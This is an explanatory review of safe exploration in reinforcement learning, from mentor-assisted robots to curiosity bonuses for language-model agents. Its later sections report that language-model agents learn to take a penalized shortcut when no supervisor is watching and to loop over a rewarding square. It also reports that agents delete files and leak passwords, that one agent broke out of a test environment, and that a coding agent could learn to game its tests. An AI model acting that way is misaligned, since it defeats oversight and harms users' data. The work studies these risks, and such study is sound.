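Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, counts the agent's losses from the start of its life, so an irreversible mistake, or trap, counts against it permanently. The agent can take an action itself or delegate the choice to an advisor. The advisor never enters a trap, but in each state it needs only a small probability, at least ε, of taking the best long-run action.

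The agent considers a finite list of hypotheses about how the world works and how the advisor behaves, and it plans much as Thompson sampling does. It takes an action itself only if, under every hypothesis still on the list, the advisor has some chance of taking that action. Otherwise the action might lead to a trap, so the agent delegates to the advisor.

Suppose the robot faces the heaven and hell buttons with two hypotheses, one for each arrangement. Neither button passes the check, so the robot delegates to the advisor. If the advisor presses the left button, the robot can rule out the hypothesis that left is hell, because the advisor would never press the hell button. The robot then knows which button is safe without the risk of testing one itself.

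Kosoy proved upper limits on the agent's regret and the number of times it delegates. If its planning horizon, 1/(1 − γ), grows from 100 steps to a million, the limit on total regret grows 1,000-fold and the limit on delegations only tenfold. Regret is measured against the best possible policy, so the agent can learn to do much better than an advisor who rarely takes the best action.

The result applies only when the numbers of hypotheses, states and actions are finite. Both limits grow slightly faster than N^1.5, where N is the number of hypotheses, so 100 times as many hypotheses make the limits more than 1,000 times as large. The agent also drops hypotheses that become too improbable, with a small risk of dropping the true one.

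### Asking about unfamiliar situations

An agent could eventually ask about every state if the number of states were finite. A robot with a camera has too many possible states to ask about each one, so it has to apply the answer from one situation to others. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies when this can work. It assigns each step a probability of avoiding catastrophe and multiplies these probabilities to get the agent's overall chance of avoiding it.

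Their first result is that if the mentor's policy can be arbitrarily complicated, then in the worst case an agent either keeps asking at a steady rate or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. This is true even if the mentor would certainly avoid one.

The proof divides the possible situations into sections, each with one safe action and one that carries a small risk. Knowing which action is safe in one section doesn't help the robot choose in another. Suppose the robot takes a million steps across 10,000 sections and asks 1,000 questions. It must guess in at least 9,000 sections, and it will be wrong in about half of those. If a wrong action carries an average risk of 1 in 40,000, the robot's chance of avoiding catastrophe is only about 1 in 77,000.

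Real mentors usually follow simpler rules. Suppose the robot knows that its mentor uses every ramp up to some maximum slope and no steeper ones, but doesn't know that maximum. One answer about a ramp settles the question for either all gentler ramps or all steeper ones. The VC dimension, a standard measure of a rule's complexity, is the largest number of situations for which every combination of yes and no answers is possible. It is 1 for the ramp rule, because the mentor can't accept a steep ramp and refuse a gentler one.

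Plaut, Zhu and Russell proved that an agent can avoid catastrophe almost as well as its mentor, while asking less and less often, if the set of policies the mentor might be following has finite VC dimension and the agent's situations aren't too concentrated in a narrow range. The second condition is unnecessary if the set is also finite by a stricter measure of complexity. They also assume that the mentor's answers carry over to similar situations, so that using the answer from a situation at distance x adds a risk of at most L × x, for some constant L.

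The agent estimates the mentor's policy and asks the mentor questions at random times to improve that estimate. It also asks before taking an action if the mentor has never recommended that action in a similar enough situation. The random questions limit how often the agent is wrong, and the questions about unfamiliar situations limit how much harm each mistake can do.

Plaut and colleagues extended this result in 2025 to agents that must also earn reward. They send the agent and the mentor off separately from the same starting state and compare their total rewards, so a fall down the stairs counts against the agent here too. If mistakes add a total risk R over T steps, the agent loses at most about T × R in reward, because one irreversible mistake can cost it everything that follows. They reduce R in proportion to T^(−1/(2n+2)), where n is how many numbers describe a state. Apart from logarithmic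 factors, the limits on both regret and questions then grow as

T^((2n+1)/(2n+2))

This is slower than T, so the agent asks less and less often, but the improvement becomes tiny as n grows. The table ignores constant factors, so its question counts show only how the limit scales.

| Numbers describing a state (n) | Exponent | Questions in a million steps | Increase in T needed to cut the rate of asking to a tenth |
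|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3/4 | 32,000 | 10⁴-fold |
| 3 | 7/8 | 178,000 | 10⁸-fold |
| 10 | 21/22 | 534,000 | 10²²-fold |

If ten numbers described its surroundings, the agent would ask for help on more than half of its first million steps. Each camera image in the apple-collecting experiment consisted of 20,736 numbers, so a real robot would need a far more compact description. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge their algorithm isn't ready for practical use, and suggest that starting with existing data could greatly reduce the number of questions.

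Unlike Kosoy's agent, theirs doesn't need a list of possible worlds. It learns only from the mentor's answers and never sees a reward. But it is only guaranteed to come close to the mentor's performance, while Kosoy's agent can approach the best possible performance.

### Robots that call for help when they are stuck

Xie, Tajwar and colleagues (2022), in *When to Ask for Help*, built an agent that alerts a person when it needs a reset, so nobody has to watch it constantly. The agent trains a classifier to recognize irreversible states, such as a mug lying out of reach, and learns to avoid them because it receives a penalty for entering them. It asks for help when the classifier indicates that it is probably already in such a state, not before it enters one.

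When the person arrives to reset the robot, they also label what has happened since the last reset. They don't have to check every step, because every state after the first irreversible one is irreversible too. They can find the first one among 25,000 steps with about 15 labels by checking the middle of the recording, then the middle of the half that contains the change, and so on.

In simulated tasks with a mug and a peg, the agent needed 80 and 124 resets respectively, or roughly one for every 25,000 steps. This was up to 15 times fewer than earlier methods. It also needed about 1,000 labels in the first task and 2,100 in the second. The researchers left tests on real robots to future work.

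In a maze with inescapable trenches, the classifier correctly labeled the path to the goal reversible but labeled everywhere else irreversible, including places the agent could have left. Xie and colleagues regard this as helpful because it kept the agent from exploring places that didn't matter for the task. The same mislabeling would be a serious error for an agent meant to learn about the whole maze.

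The agent also learned faster in the maze when it moved at random after judging that it was stuck, because it then saw more of the trenches. On a real landing, an agent that wrongly judged it was stuck near the stairs would move at random and could fall down them.

Newer systems also automate the decision to step in. *UniIntervene++* (2026) describes a second learned program that decides when to interrupt a robot, which correction to make and when to return control. A person can take over if the program fails. The paper also discusses ThriftyDAgger, an earlier method that bases its interventions on novelty and risk. Novelty alone would be a poor guide to danger because unfamiliar things, such as a new poster in the lobby, can be harmless.

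### What can go wrong when an agent asks

People can be too slow to stop a robot in time. In Pong, the person took 0.8 seconds per observation, and a robot travelling at 1 metre per second would move 80 cm in that time. The researchers had to slow the games down while the person was overseeing them, but a robot sliding towards a staircase can't be slowed down in the same way. *Trial without Error* suggests that in some environments the agent could hold back any action that might lead somewhere new until a person has had time to evaluate it. This would work for opening a door, but not for a robot that has to keep its balance while it waits.

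People also make mistakes, as the Road Runner labels and the contractors' falls show. In *Trial without Error*, the supervisors were two of the researchers, and they worked for only a few hours, which is little evidence of how alert a hired supervisor would be after months of uneventful days. An agent that rarely asks would spare the supervisor most of the watching, but its questions might then interrupt someone who has lost track of what the robot is doing.

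A mentor can also avoid danger without recognizing it. Cohen, Catt and Hutter accept that if a person can recognize dangerous actions as they arise, blocking those actions is better than Mentee's method because it interferes less with the agent. But they expect that in complex environments, people often avoid dangerous sequences of actions only because the sequences are complicated and unfamiliar. For example, an engineer might never have opened a plant's valves in a certain order, and might see nothing wrong if a robot proposed it. An overseer who only blocks actions would let the robot go ahead, whereas an engineer at the controls would probably do something else, which the robot would copy.

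Finally, the agent has to recognize unfamiliar situations. Plaut and colleagues assume that it can measure perfectly how similar two situations are, and they note that detecting unfamiliar inputs reliably is still a major open problem. A polished tile may look almost the same as a rough one on camera, so the robot could apply the mentor's answer about the rough tile and slide. The robot could also waste the mentor's time by treating a familiar place as new. If the lobby screen keeps showing new pictures, a similarity measure based on the whole image could make the robot ask repeatedly about the same harmless spot. In theory, Mentee's information gain would fade there, but Mentee's beliefs cover every computable world, and a real robot can only approximate them.

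## Does the conflict arise in language-model agents?

Language models explore partly by varying their answers during training. In a common method, the model writes several answers to the same maths problem, a program marks each one, and training makes the answers that scored above the group's average more likely. If all the answers contain the same mistake, they all get the same score and the model learns nothing from the problem.

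Language-model agents also explore by running code, opening web pages and reading files. *Agent-Editing World Model* (2026) gives rules for labelling actions as exploratory. For example, an action counts if it surveys files before the agent knows which ones matter, or if it fails in a way that reveals a missing tool.

A language-model agent that tries a strange command can delete a file, whereas a strange answer to a maths problem only gets a low mark. *Planarian* (2026) lists deleted files, wrong software packages and faulty database entries among the possible side effects of an agent's actions. It argues that agents need a way to restore the machine to an earlier state, both to undo such mistakes and to try out alternative plans. This works like a reset, but it can't undo effects outside the machine, such as a sent email.

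### A bonus for surprising answers

Dai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *CDE*, gave a language model a curiosity bonus while it learned to solve maths problems. They first tried counting how often it had given each kind of answer. To do this they sorted answers into groups using the model's internal representations, but most answers fell into the same few groups, so the counts were of little use. They then used the model's own surprise at its answer:

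B = −(1/T) Σ log p_t

Here p_t is the probability that the model gave to the t-th token (a word or part of a word) when it wrote the answer, and T is the number of tokens. The total reward is

r + ω × min( |r| / κ, αB )

where r is 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. The researchers set κ to 3 and α to 1, so the bonus can never exceed a third of the task reward. The weight ω falls during training. The table shows some rewards when ω is 1.

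| Answer | Surprise (B) | Reward without the cap | Reward with the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and familiar | 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Correct and unusual | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.33 |
| Wrong and familiar | 0.1 | −0.9 | −0.9 |
| Gibberish | 3 | 2 | −0.67 |

Without the cap, gibberish would get the highest reward, because the model assigns it very low probability. The cap ensures that a wrong answer always gets a negative reward, however original it is.

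The bonus raised the average accuracy of a model with 4 billion parameters from 48.2% to 50.6% across four sets of maths problems. On problems from two years of the AIME, a difficult American school competition, accuracy rose by 2.5 points to about 23%. The improvement depended on reducing the bonus over time, since average accuracy stayed at 48.2% with a constant weight. The best schedule kept the bonus high at first and then cut it abruptly.

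The bonus also kept the model less confident in its wrong answers than in its correct ones, because a confident mistake earns a smaller bonus. In ordinary training, the model gradually became equally confident in both. The difference in confidence could help an agent decide when to ask for help, but Dai and colleagues tested only maths.

The cap protects only what the task reward measures. Suppose an agent has to free disk space and can either clear a temporary folder or delete an old backup. If the checking program measures only free space, both actions earn a task reward of 1. If deleting the backup is the more surprising choice, it can earn up to 1.33, and training will favour it. The penalty on unfamiliar answers described earlier would favour clearing the temporary folder.

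### Rewards for exploratory actions

Other researchers reward what an agent does instead of how surprising its answers are. In *Incentivizing Self-Learning in Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model earns a bonus for consulting a textbook while solving a problem. As in CDE, the bonus has limits. It shrinks during training, and the model receives it only if its final answer is correct. *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction* (2026) rewards the agent for each turn that increases its belief in the correct answer, which is closer to rewarding information gain.

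*Screenshots or Tools?* (2026) describes a bonus for agents that operate a computer. The agent earns it for each new tool call that succeeds, unless the call only reads data, and whether or not the task is completed. Excluding read-only calls stops the agent from collecting bonuses for calls that have no effect, but it also means the agent can earn a bonus for overwriting a file and not for inspecting it.

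In *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents*, Dupty, Guo and colleagues (2026) penalize repetition instead of rewarding novelty, because a strong reward for novelty could draw the agent away from its task. The agent loses a fortieth of the reward for success each time an action produces an observation it has already had in that episode. In ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, their agent succeeded 94.0% of the time, compared with 86.7% for an earlier training method. They also trained two agents that differed only in the penalty. After 100 training steps, 59% of observations were repeats for the agent without the penalty, compared with 37% for the agent with it.

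This penalty is small and keeps the agent focused on its task, but it isn't designed to prevent harm. An agent that lists a folder's contents again before deleting the folder receives the penalty if nothing has changed. There is no penalty for the deletion if it produces a message the agent hasn't seen before.

Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, reward exploration more directly. They list the places, objects and possible actions in a text environment and reward the agent for the share it discovers. Training on tasks alone had made agents explore less. One model's coverage fell from 28.5% to 18.8%, and in one example an agent trained this way stopped exploring after a single step. With exploration mixed into its training, the same model's task success rate rose from 73.9% to 77.2%, and to 79.5% if it could look around before starting.

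Ye and colleagues instruct the agent to carry out actions and observe the results instead of assuming what will happen, and to keep track of which actions are irreversible. In a text game, the agent can learn that an action is irreversible by trying it, but on a company's server it would learn this too late. Ye and colleagues recommend permission controls, monitoring and human oversight for high-stakes actions in real use.

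### When an agent explores too little

More exploration could also make an agent safer if it behaves badly only because it never found a better option. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, report several apparent examples. They turned the AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small test environments from 2017, into text games for language models. In some of these environments, the agent receives a reward, and a separate hidden score measures whether it behaves as intended.

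In one environment, the shortest route to the goal crosses a penalized square. Crossing it always lowers a hidden score but reduces the agent's reward only if a supervisor is present. Four models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, all settled on the shortcut during training. According to the researchers, the models never discovered the safe path around the square. With the smallest models, the reward rose sharply while the hidden score stayed near zero. With the largest, the reward reached about 40 and the hidden score about 25. None of the models had shown such a gap before training.

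Çağatan and Zhao attribute this to the models' competence. An agent that started by moving at random would sometimes find the safe path by chance, but a language model can already navigate the grid well enough to head straight for the nearest reward. Training then reinforces that choice before the model has tried anything else.

Too little exploration is probably only part of the explanation. When the supervisor is absent, the shortcut earns more reward than the safe path, so an agent that knew both routes would still have a reason to take the shortcut. The same problem affects a second environment, in which a boat should complete laps of a track. The 7- and 14-billion-parameter models learned to move back and forth over one rewarding square, earning about 22. A much larger model, tested without this training, did complete laps but earned only about 24, so finding the intended behaviour would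 have added little to the smaller models' reward.

A third environment, an island surrounded by water, gives clearer evidence that too little exploration can be unsafe, because the reward and the safety score are the same. Most of the models headed for the water. They seemed to mistake it for the goal, since reaching either ends the episode. The agent loses 1 point per step, so drowning quickly also scored better than wandering without finding the goal. In one run, the largest model found the real goal and scored close to the maximum, so an agent that had explored the island more widely would have had a better option than drowning.

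The researchers tried several ways to increase exploration:

- A prompt that told the model to consider unexplored areas only delayed the shortcut.
- Showing the model its last ten steps instead of two made no difference.
- A small bonus for randomness in the choice of words had no effect on the unsafe behaviour, and a bonus ten times larger made the model's output incoherent.

None of these gives the agent a reward for reaching new states, so the study doesn't show whether a curiosity bonus would have helped. The penalty on repeated observations might have broken the boat's back-and-forth loop, though it would also have penalized every lap after the first.

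### Are these agents curious at all?

Agents can also come across something important and ignore it. *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (Engländer, Althammer and colleagues, 2026) planted complete solutions in agents' environments. On a set of command-line tasks, agents found the solution in 79% to 81% of runs but opened or used it in only 37% to 50%. On a set of everyday tasks in simulated apps, agents saw a note explaining that a certain command would return the complete solution in more than 90% of runs, but used the command in fewer than 7%.

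Engländer and colleagues found that agents used planted solutions less often when they had a file-editing tool, and more often on some tasks when they could reason for longer. Inattention explains this pattern more easily than a reluctance to cheat does. These experiments used models from 2025, and some models explore much better when asked. In tests by Ye and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.5 discovered 89.5% of the listed places, objects and actions when told to explore freely.

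Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, argue that current agents don't explore out of curiosity at all. The authors include Schmidhuber, the pioneer of artificial curiosity. A model that produces more varied answers is still drawing them from the same fixed distribution, and it may learn nothing about its environment. They propose that a curious agent should

- predict how its environment will respond to its actions,
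- improve those predictions from what it observes,
- choose actions that it expects to improve its predictions, and
- keep what it has learned after the observations have left its context, the text that the model can currently take into account.

An open-ended curious agent would also choose what to investigate. By this standard, CDE doesn't make a model curious, because its bonus measures the model's surprise at its own words rather than at the world.

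One objection is that a language model already learns from its context, since its predictions improve as observations accumulate there. Amayuelas and colleagues accept that this could meet the first two of the four conditions. But the agent still doesn't choose its actions in order to learn from them, and it loses the improvement when the observations drop out of its context. Their example of a system that meets all four is WorldLLM, which keeps a written list of hypotheses and revises it after each observation.

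The paper says almost nothing about harm. It leaves open how to balance curiosity against the agent's task, and mentions only in its last sentence that curiosity should stay "aligned with human interests". Yet the third condition would raise the same problem as the robot and the unidentified cable. The paper suggests testing this condition by checking whether an agent prefers the more informative of two actions that are about equally useful for its task. If pulling the plug taught the robot more than reading the tag, the robot would pass the test by pulling it.

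Some of the other conditions could make an agent safer. An agent that can predict that a command will erase a disk can avoid the command without first trying it, and an agent that remembers the result of a dangerous test doesn't need to repeat it.

### Exploration that the agent chooses

Designers can limit the exploration they impose during training more easily than the exploration an agent chooses. They impose it through random choices and bonuses like CDE's, which give the training process more varied data even if they lower the agent's reward in the current episode. Researchers call this across-episode exploration. In within-episode exploration, the agent gathers information because it has learned that doing so helps with its current task. For example, a coding agent might read a configuration file before editing a program. The two kinds become harder to separate if the agent keeps learning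 while people use it.

Imposed exploration follows a rule the designers wrote. They can make the agent's choices less random, cap the exploration bonus or confine training to a disposable machine. If the agent explores by occasionally acting at random, they can also ask how much damage a random action could do in that environment.

No separate setting controls how much an agent chooses to explore, because the same network decides when to open a file and when to finish the job. Setting CDE's weight ω to zero removes the bonus, but the model may keep habits it learned from it. An observer may also be unable to tell whether an agent is opening a file of passwords to explore or because the task requires it.

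The agent also explores to pursue the goal it has learned, which may differ from the one its designers intended. Suppose they want working software, but training has taught a coding agent only to make the automated tests pass. The agent then has a reason to learn how the tests work, but not whether the software does what its users need. Further exploration would make it better at passing tests without correcting its goal. Permission controls and shields can still block an action regardless of the agent's reason for it, but they have to cover every route the agent might find.

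### How little direct evidence there is

No study seems to have measured whether a curiosity bonus makes language-model agents do more harm in real use. Dai et al. measured accuracy in maths, and Dupty et al. and Ye et al. measured success and exploration in simulated environments, but none of them counted harmful actions.

Agents without any known curiosity bonus already do damage. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 207 reported incidents and exploits in which agents harmed people's files. Agents overwrote or otherwise altered files in 44% of the cases, deleted them in 39% and leaked secrets such as passwords in 17%. Some of this harm was irreversible, because nobody can make a leaked password secret again. The paper concludes that neither users nor agents can reliably recognize what a tool call will do to the files. Exploration is dangerous for the same reason, that the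 agent doesn't know what its actions will do, but these incidents don't show that the agents were seeking the unknown.

In 2026, agents also broke out of test environments and into outside systems. Outside experts interviewed in *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) described one such case as an agent pursuing its assigned goal. One stressed that the agent had gone far beyond what its developers intended, but didn't attribute this to malicious goals of its own. The case is therefore an example of an agent exploring to complete a task, and isn't evidence of curiosity.

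Researchers could test for the conflict directly by comparing two agents that differ only in their curiosity bonus and counting each agent's destructive actions. Dupty and colleagues made the same kind of comparison for their penalty. Researchers could run the curiosity test on disposable copies of real machines, so that deletions would not affect the originals.

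## How much must an agent leave unlearned to stay safe?

A careful agent may learn more slowly than a reckless one. It may also stay out of some places permanently, including harmless ones, and it may depend on knowledge it can't safely collect for itself, such as a mentor's answers or a starting policy that people already trust. More experience makes up for slower learning, but it may never lead the agent back to a region it has ruled out, and it can't provide what the agent needed to know before its first step.

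### How much longer safe learning takes

Reward-free exploration gives a clean measure of the delay. The agent first explores without a task, and must then be able to find a good policy for any reward function its designers choose. *Safe Exploration Incurs Nearly No Additional Sample Complexity for Reward-free RL* (Huang, Yang and Liang, 2022) added a limit on the expected harm from each exploratory episode.

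Their agent starts with a baseline policy that its designers know to be safe, and follows it until its model predicts the baseline's cost accurately enough. From then on it considers every policy whose predicted cost, plus an allowance for the model's errors, fits the limit. It follows whichever of these it is most uncertain about, and stops once that uncertainty is small. The number of episodes it needs is at most of the order of

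(HS²A / Δ²) × (1/ε² + 1/κ²)

S and A are the numbers of states and actions, H is the number of steps in an episode, and ε is how far the final policy may fall short of the best one. Costs are scaled so that no episode costs more than 1. The baseline's cost is at least κ below the limit, and the safest possible policy's cost is Δ below it. Without a cost limit, the bound is HS²A/ε².

The limit therefore doesn't change how the bound grows with the size of the problem, which is what the title refers to, but it can multiply the bound by a large constant. Suppose the limit is 0.1, the baseline has a cost of 0.05 and the safest policy has a cost of 0, so that κ is 0.05 and Δ is 0.1. If ε is 0.01, the bound is 104 times as large as it would be without a limit.

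Like any limit on expected cost, this one allows rare harm. If a route through the kitchen always incurs the maximum cost of 1, the delivery robot can take that route with probability 1/19 in each episode and follow the baseline otherwise. Its expected cost is then exactly 0.1, which is within the limit, but over 1,900 episodes it causes about 100 kitchen accidents. The proof uses mixtures like this one to show that the agent becomes well informed even about policies it could never follow in every episode. If the limit is zero, no such mixture is possible, and the theorem doesn't apply.

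An agent needs some of the extra data to ensure that its final policy is safe, not to explore carefully. Liu, Li and Yang (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*, proved that if the final policy may slightly exceed the limit on safety cost, an agent needs no more data than it would without a limit, apart from logarithmic factors. If the final policy must respect the limit exactly, their bound grows by a factor of H²/ζ², where H is the number of steps in an episode and ζ is the widest margin by which any policy can meet the limit. Each step can cost up to 1, so with 100-step episodes and a margin of 10, the factor is 100. Their agent can still exceed the limit while it learns, because it is designed to underestimate the cost of actions it has rarely tried.

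*Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (2025) proves that, in a related problem, the 1/ζ² factor is unavoidable in the worst case, even for an algorithm that can sample any action in any state without having to travel there or stay safe on the way. When the limit leaves little room, the algorithm needs a lot of data to distinguish a policy that just meets the limit from one that just breaks it.

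*Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* (Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) extends the guarantee of safety in every episode to problems with too many states to visit one by one, provided they have a certain linear structure. Its upper limit on regret is inversely proportional to the known safe policy's margin. Nobody knows whether a better algorithm could avoid this dependence on the margin.

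Xiong, Du and Huang (2023), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints*, studied agents that start without a known safe policy. They counted harm at each step, so that careful steps can't offset a dangerous one. Their agent begins by treating everything as safe and finds the dangers by running into them. In reward-free exploration it needs nearly as little data as the best unconstrained methods, but some harm is unavoidable. When the agent pursues a reward, total harm grows with the square root of the number of steps, and they proved that no algorithm can do better in the worst case. Taking 100 times as many steps therefore brings only ten times as much harm, which is reassuring if the harm is minor but not if it can be fatal.

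### Safe places that the agent never reaches

Exploring for longer may not help if dangerous ground lies between the agent and a safe place. Suppose the robot is exploring a corridor where a leak has made part of the floor slippery. The robot measures a safety score that must stay above 0. Its designers know that the score changes by at most 0.5 per metre, so a reading of 1 means the robot can safely travel less than 2 metres further. The score is 1 for the first 2 metres, then falls steadily to 0 at 4 metres. It is negative from 4 to 5 metres and positive again after that.

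| Robot's position | Reading | Distance certified ahead | Certified up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 m | 1 | 2 m | 2 m |
| 2 m | 1 | 2 m | 4 m |
| 3 m | 0.5 | 1 m | 4 m |
| 3.5 m | 0.25 | 0.5 m | 4 m |
| 3.9 m | 0.05 | 0.1 m | 4 m |

The certified stretch always ends at the edge of the strip. The score is 0 there and changes by at most 0.5 per metre, so a robot d metres short of the edge can't get a reading above 0.5d, which certifies at most d metres. Even a strip one centimetre wide would stop the robot. If its readings could be wrong by 0.1, it would stop at 3.8 metres. Even if someone could carry it across, the robot couldn't tell from its own readings whether the far side was safe.

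This limit applies to any algorithm that must avoid unsafe states. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) uses the same kind of rule to define the largest area that any algorithm could certify without entering an unsafe state. The area includes only places that the agent can certify as safe, reach safely and return from safely. The paper proves that its algorithm, SafeMDP, explores all of this area to a chosen accuracy after a finite number of measurements.

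The researchers tested SafeMDP with a simulated rover on a real map of Mars, 120 by 70 metres, with a crater that the rover couldn't leave. In 525 rounds, the rover explored more than 80% of the ground it could safely reach and stayed out of the crater. A version that didn't check for a way back soon got stuck. They used narrower safety margins than their theorem requires because the full margins make the rover very cautious.

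Li, Duennbier and colleagues (2024), in *Global Safe Sequential Learning via Efficient Knowledge Transfer*, proved a similar limit for agents that judge safety with a standard Gaussian process. A measurement is less informative about places further away, and far enough from all the data, the model returns to its initial guess, which is too uncertain to count as safe. In their example, the model classed any point more than about 0.563 units from its nearest measurement as unsafe. A second safe region lay more than 0.7 units away, so the agent could never reach it, whichever measurements it chose.

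The 2020 paper *Safe Reinforcement Learning in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* gives an idea of how much reward an agent can lose by staying safe. Simulated rovers explored Martian terrain using five safe methods, and none took an unsafe action. They collected between 34% and 81% of the reward of a rover that knew the safety and reward of every place from the start. SafeMDP, which isn't designed to collect reward, collected the least. The totals cover the time each rover spent exploring, so they don't show how much of the loss came from delay and how much from places it never reached.

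### Learning about a place without going there

The robot might still find out about the far side of the strip from a simulator, a learned model, another robot's records, or similar places it already knows. Each of these requires an assumption that links the evidence to the far side.

Designers who use a simulator have to assume a limit on its errors. Vignola and colleagues express this limit as a number B, which bounds the difference between the simulator and reality. The agent can begin only if some policy is safe under every version of reality that B allows. Suppose a simulator predicts that a robot will stop 40 cm short of a person, and the designers require at least 10 cm. If the prediction could be off by 25 cm, the worst case is 15 cm and the robot can start. If it could be off by 35 cm, the worst case is 5 cm and the robot can't start.

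A poor simulator also makes safety harder to compute. The method checks each policy in many sampled models, and the proof requires enough models that at least one is close to the truth. If four numbers describe a state, raising B from 1 to 2 multiplies the required number of models by about 400. The researchers found that far fewer were enough in practice.

In a recent experiment by Wendl and colleagues, a race car started with a policy from a simulator, and learning on the real car about doubled the reward. That gain is a rough measure of how much a simulator can leave to be learned in the real world. Some of it probably had nothing to do with the simulator's errors, because the starting policy was meant to be cautious.

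An agent can also simulate dangerous behaviour without harming anyone, using a model it has learned from its own data, as SOOPER does when it plans. But the robot's data stop at the edge of the strip, so the model can only extrapolate beyond it.

Data from elsewhere can fill that gap. When Li and colleagues gave their model data from a related task, its predictions became certain enough to certify the second safe region. Such data may come from a simulator or from a setting where accidents are acceptable. In *Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration* (Yang, Simão and colleagues, 2023), an agent learns to explore safely in a controlled setting, such as a laboratory, where it may make unsafe moves. It then guides a second agent through a task where unsafe moves are no longer acceptable. Accidents then happen where they do less damage, but the method works only to the extent that the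 laboratory resembles the real task.

An agent can also use resemblance to recognize danger in a place it has no records of. Entezami and colleagues trained a classifier in a small grid, and it recognized dangerous situations in larger grids by their features. A robot could learn to recognize a wet floor the same way, though it might mistake a shiny dry floor for a wet one.

### When one history can replace another

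These substitutes raise a more basic question: when does an agent's experience contain everything it would have learned by acting differently? Viteri and colleagues turn this into a definition of exploration. They compare policies by their histories, meaning the full record of actions and observations. Policy A explores at least as well as policy B if a program can use A's history to imitate what B would have seen, starting from the same point in the same world. The program may toss coins and may use a longer history than the one it imitates, but it doesn't know which of the possible worlds is the real one. Its error is

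min over programs [ max over worlds TV(imitation, B's history) ]

TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. For any fixed length of B's history, the error must shrink to zero as A's history grows. A is strictly better if B can't imitate A in return.

Their main example is a machine with an alarm that rings once, after an unknown delay, or never rings. When the agent switches the machine on, it must permanently choose either inspection or play. If it inspects, it finds out at once whether the alarm will ever ring, but the display stays dark. If it plays, the display responds to button presses with digits in random colours, but the agent isn't told whether the alarm will ring. The agent can hear the alarm in both modes, and it already knows the rule that governs the display.

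An agent that inspects loses no information, because a program can reproduce a playing agent's history exactly by generating the digits and colours from the known rule and copying the alarm record. A playing agent can't work out from its history what inspection would have shown. Suppose it has heard no alarm for a million steps. The alarm may never ring, or it may ring on the next step. The history is identical in both worlds, but inspection would have given opposite answers, so any guessing method is wrong at least half the time in one of them. If the agent inspects with probability s, the error is (1 − s)/2, and waiting doesn't reduce it.

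Several standard bonuses nevertheless favour the display:

- An agent that maximizes a count-based bonus over 64 steps or more always skips inspection, because almost every observation after inspection is the same.
- A bonus for improbable observations has the same effect at every discount factor, since the random colours never become predictable.
- Empowerment pays one bit whenever the display is active, because the agent controls the digit.

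Maximizing information gain works better. With any discount factor below 1, the agent chooses to inspect because inspection provides the information sooner. Without discounting, it has no preference, since both modes yield two bits over an infinite lifetime. In the researchers' version, the agent starts by believing that the alarm has an even chance of never ringing, and that each possible delay is half as likely as the one before. After ten silent checks, it gives a later alarm a probability of 1 in 1,025.

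One could object that such an agent has learned nearly everything it could use. The definition is strict because the imitation has to work in every possible world, even those the agent thinks are very unlikely. Asymptotic optimality is demanding for the same reason. Viteri and colleagues show that the difficulty disappears if there are finitely many possible worlds and the agent gives each a nonzero probability. Total information gain then rewards every strict improvement in exploration. Their results also describe policies that maximize a bonus perfectly, which real agents rarely do.

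### Dangerous experiments without a safe substitute

Viteri and colleagues don't discuss safety, but their definition suggests a test for dangerous experiments. If the history of some safe policy can imitate an experiment's result, the agent can skip the experiment. They cite a standard result that limits the loss from an imperfect imitation. For example, when a decision's payoff lies between 0 and 1, relying on an imitation with an error of 0.05 lowers the best expected payoff by at most 0.05.

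By this test, the robot can learn what a fall is like without falling down the stairs if it understands gravity and can measure the drop from the landing. But it can't learn which of the Heaven or Hell buttons is heaven unless it risks pressing one or somebody tells it. Otherwise its history is the same whichever button is heaven, so its error stays at one half forever.

The far side of the slippery strip could belong in either group. If any score that changes by at most 0.5 per metre is possible, two corridors can match up to the strip and differ beyond it, and no reading from the near side will show which one the robot is in. Outside knowledge can rule out some of these possibilities. If the building plans show that the same dry floor continues from 5 metres onwards, the robot can predict readings there without crossing.

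The test is stricter than a designer needs, because it treats every fact as equally worth knowing. The robot can learn whether the unidentified cable powers the lift by reading its tag. It could learn how passengers would react to the plug being pulled only by pulling it, but it has no use for that knowledge. A missing fact matters for the robot's work only if it could change what the robot should do.

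Some gaps in what an agent learns would remain even without a safety requirement. In another of Viteri and colleagues' examples, the agent can learn one of two unknown bits, but its first choice permanently prevents it from learning the other. A robot with a single-use key and two locked rooms faces the same limit. The errors for the two bits always add up to at least one half, so no policy can learn both, however unsafe it is.

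The assumptions that replace dangerous experiments are hard to check. If the building plans are out of date, every reading on the near side of the strip will still match them, and the robot will discover the mistake only by crossing. Viteri and colleagues list validating such assumptions, which link what an agent has observed to what it has never tried, as an open problem.
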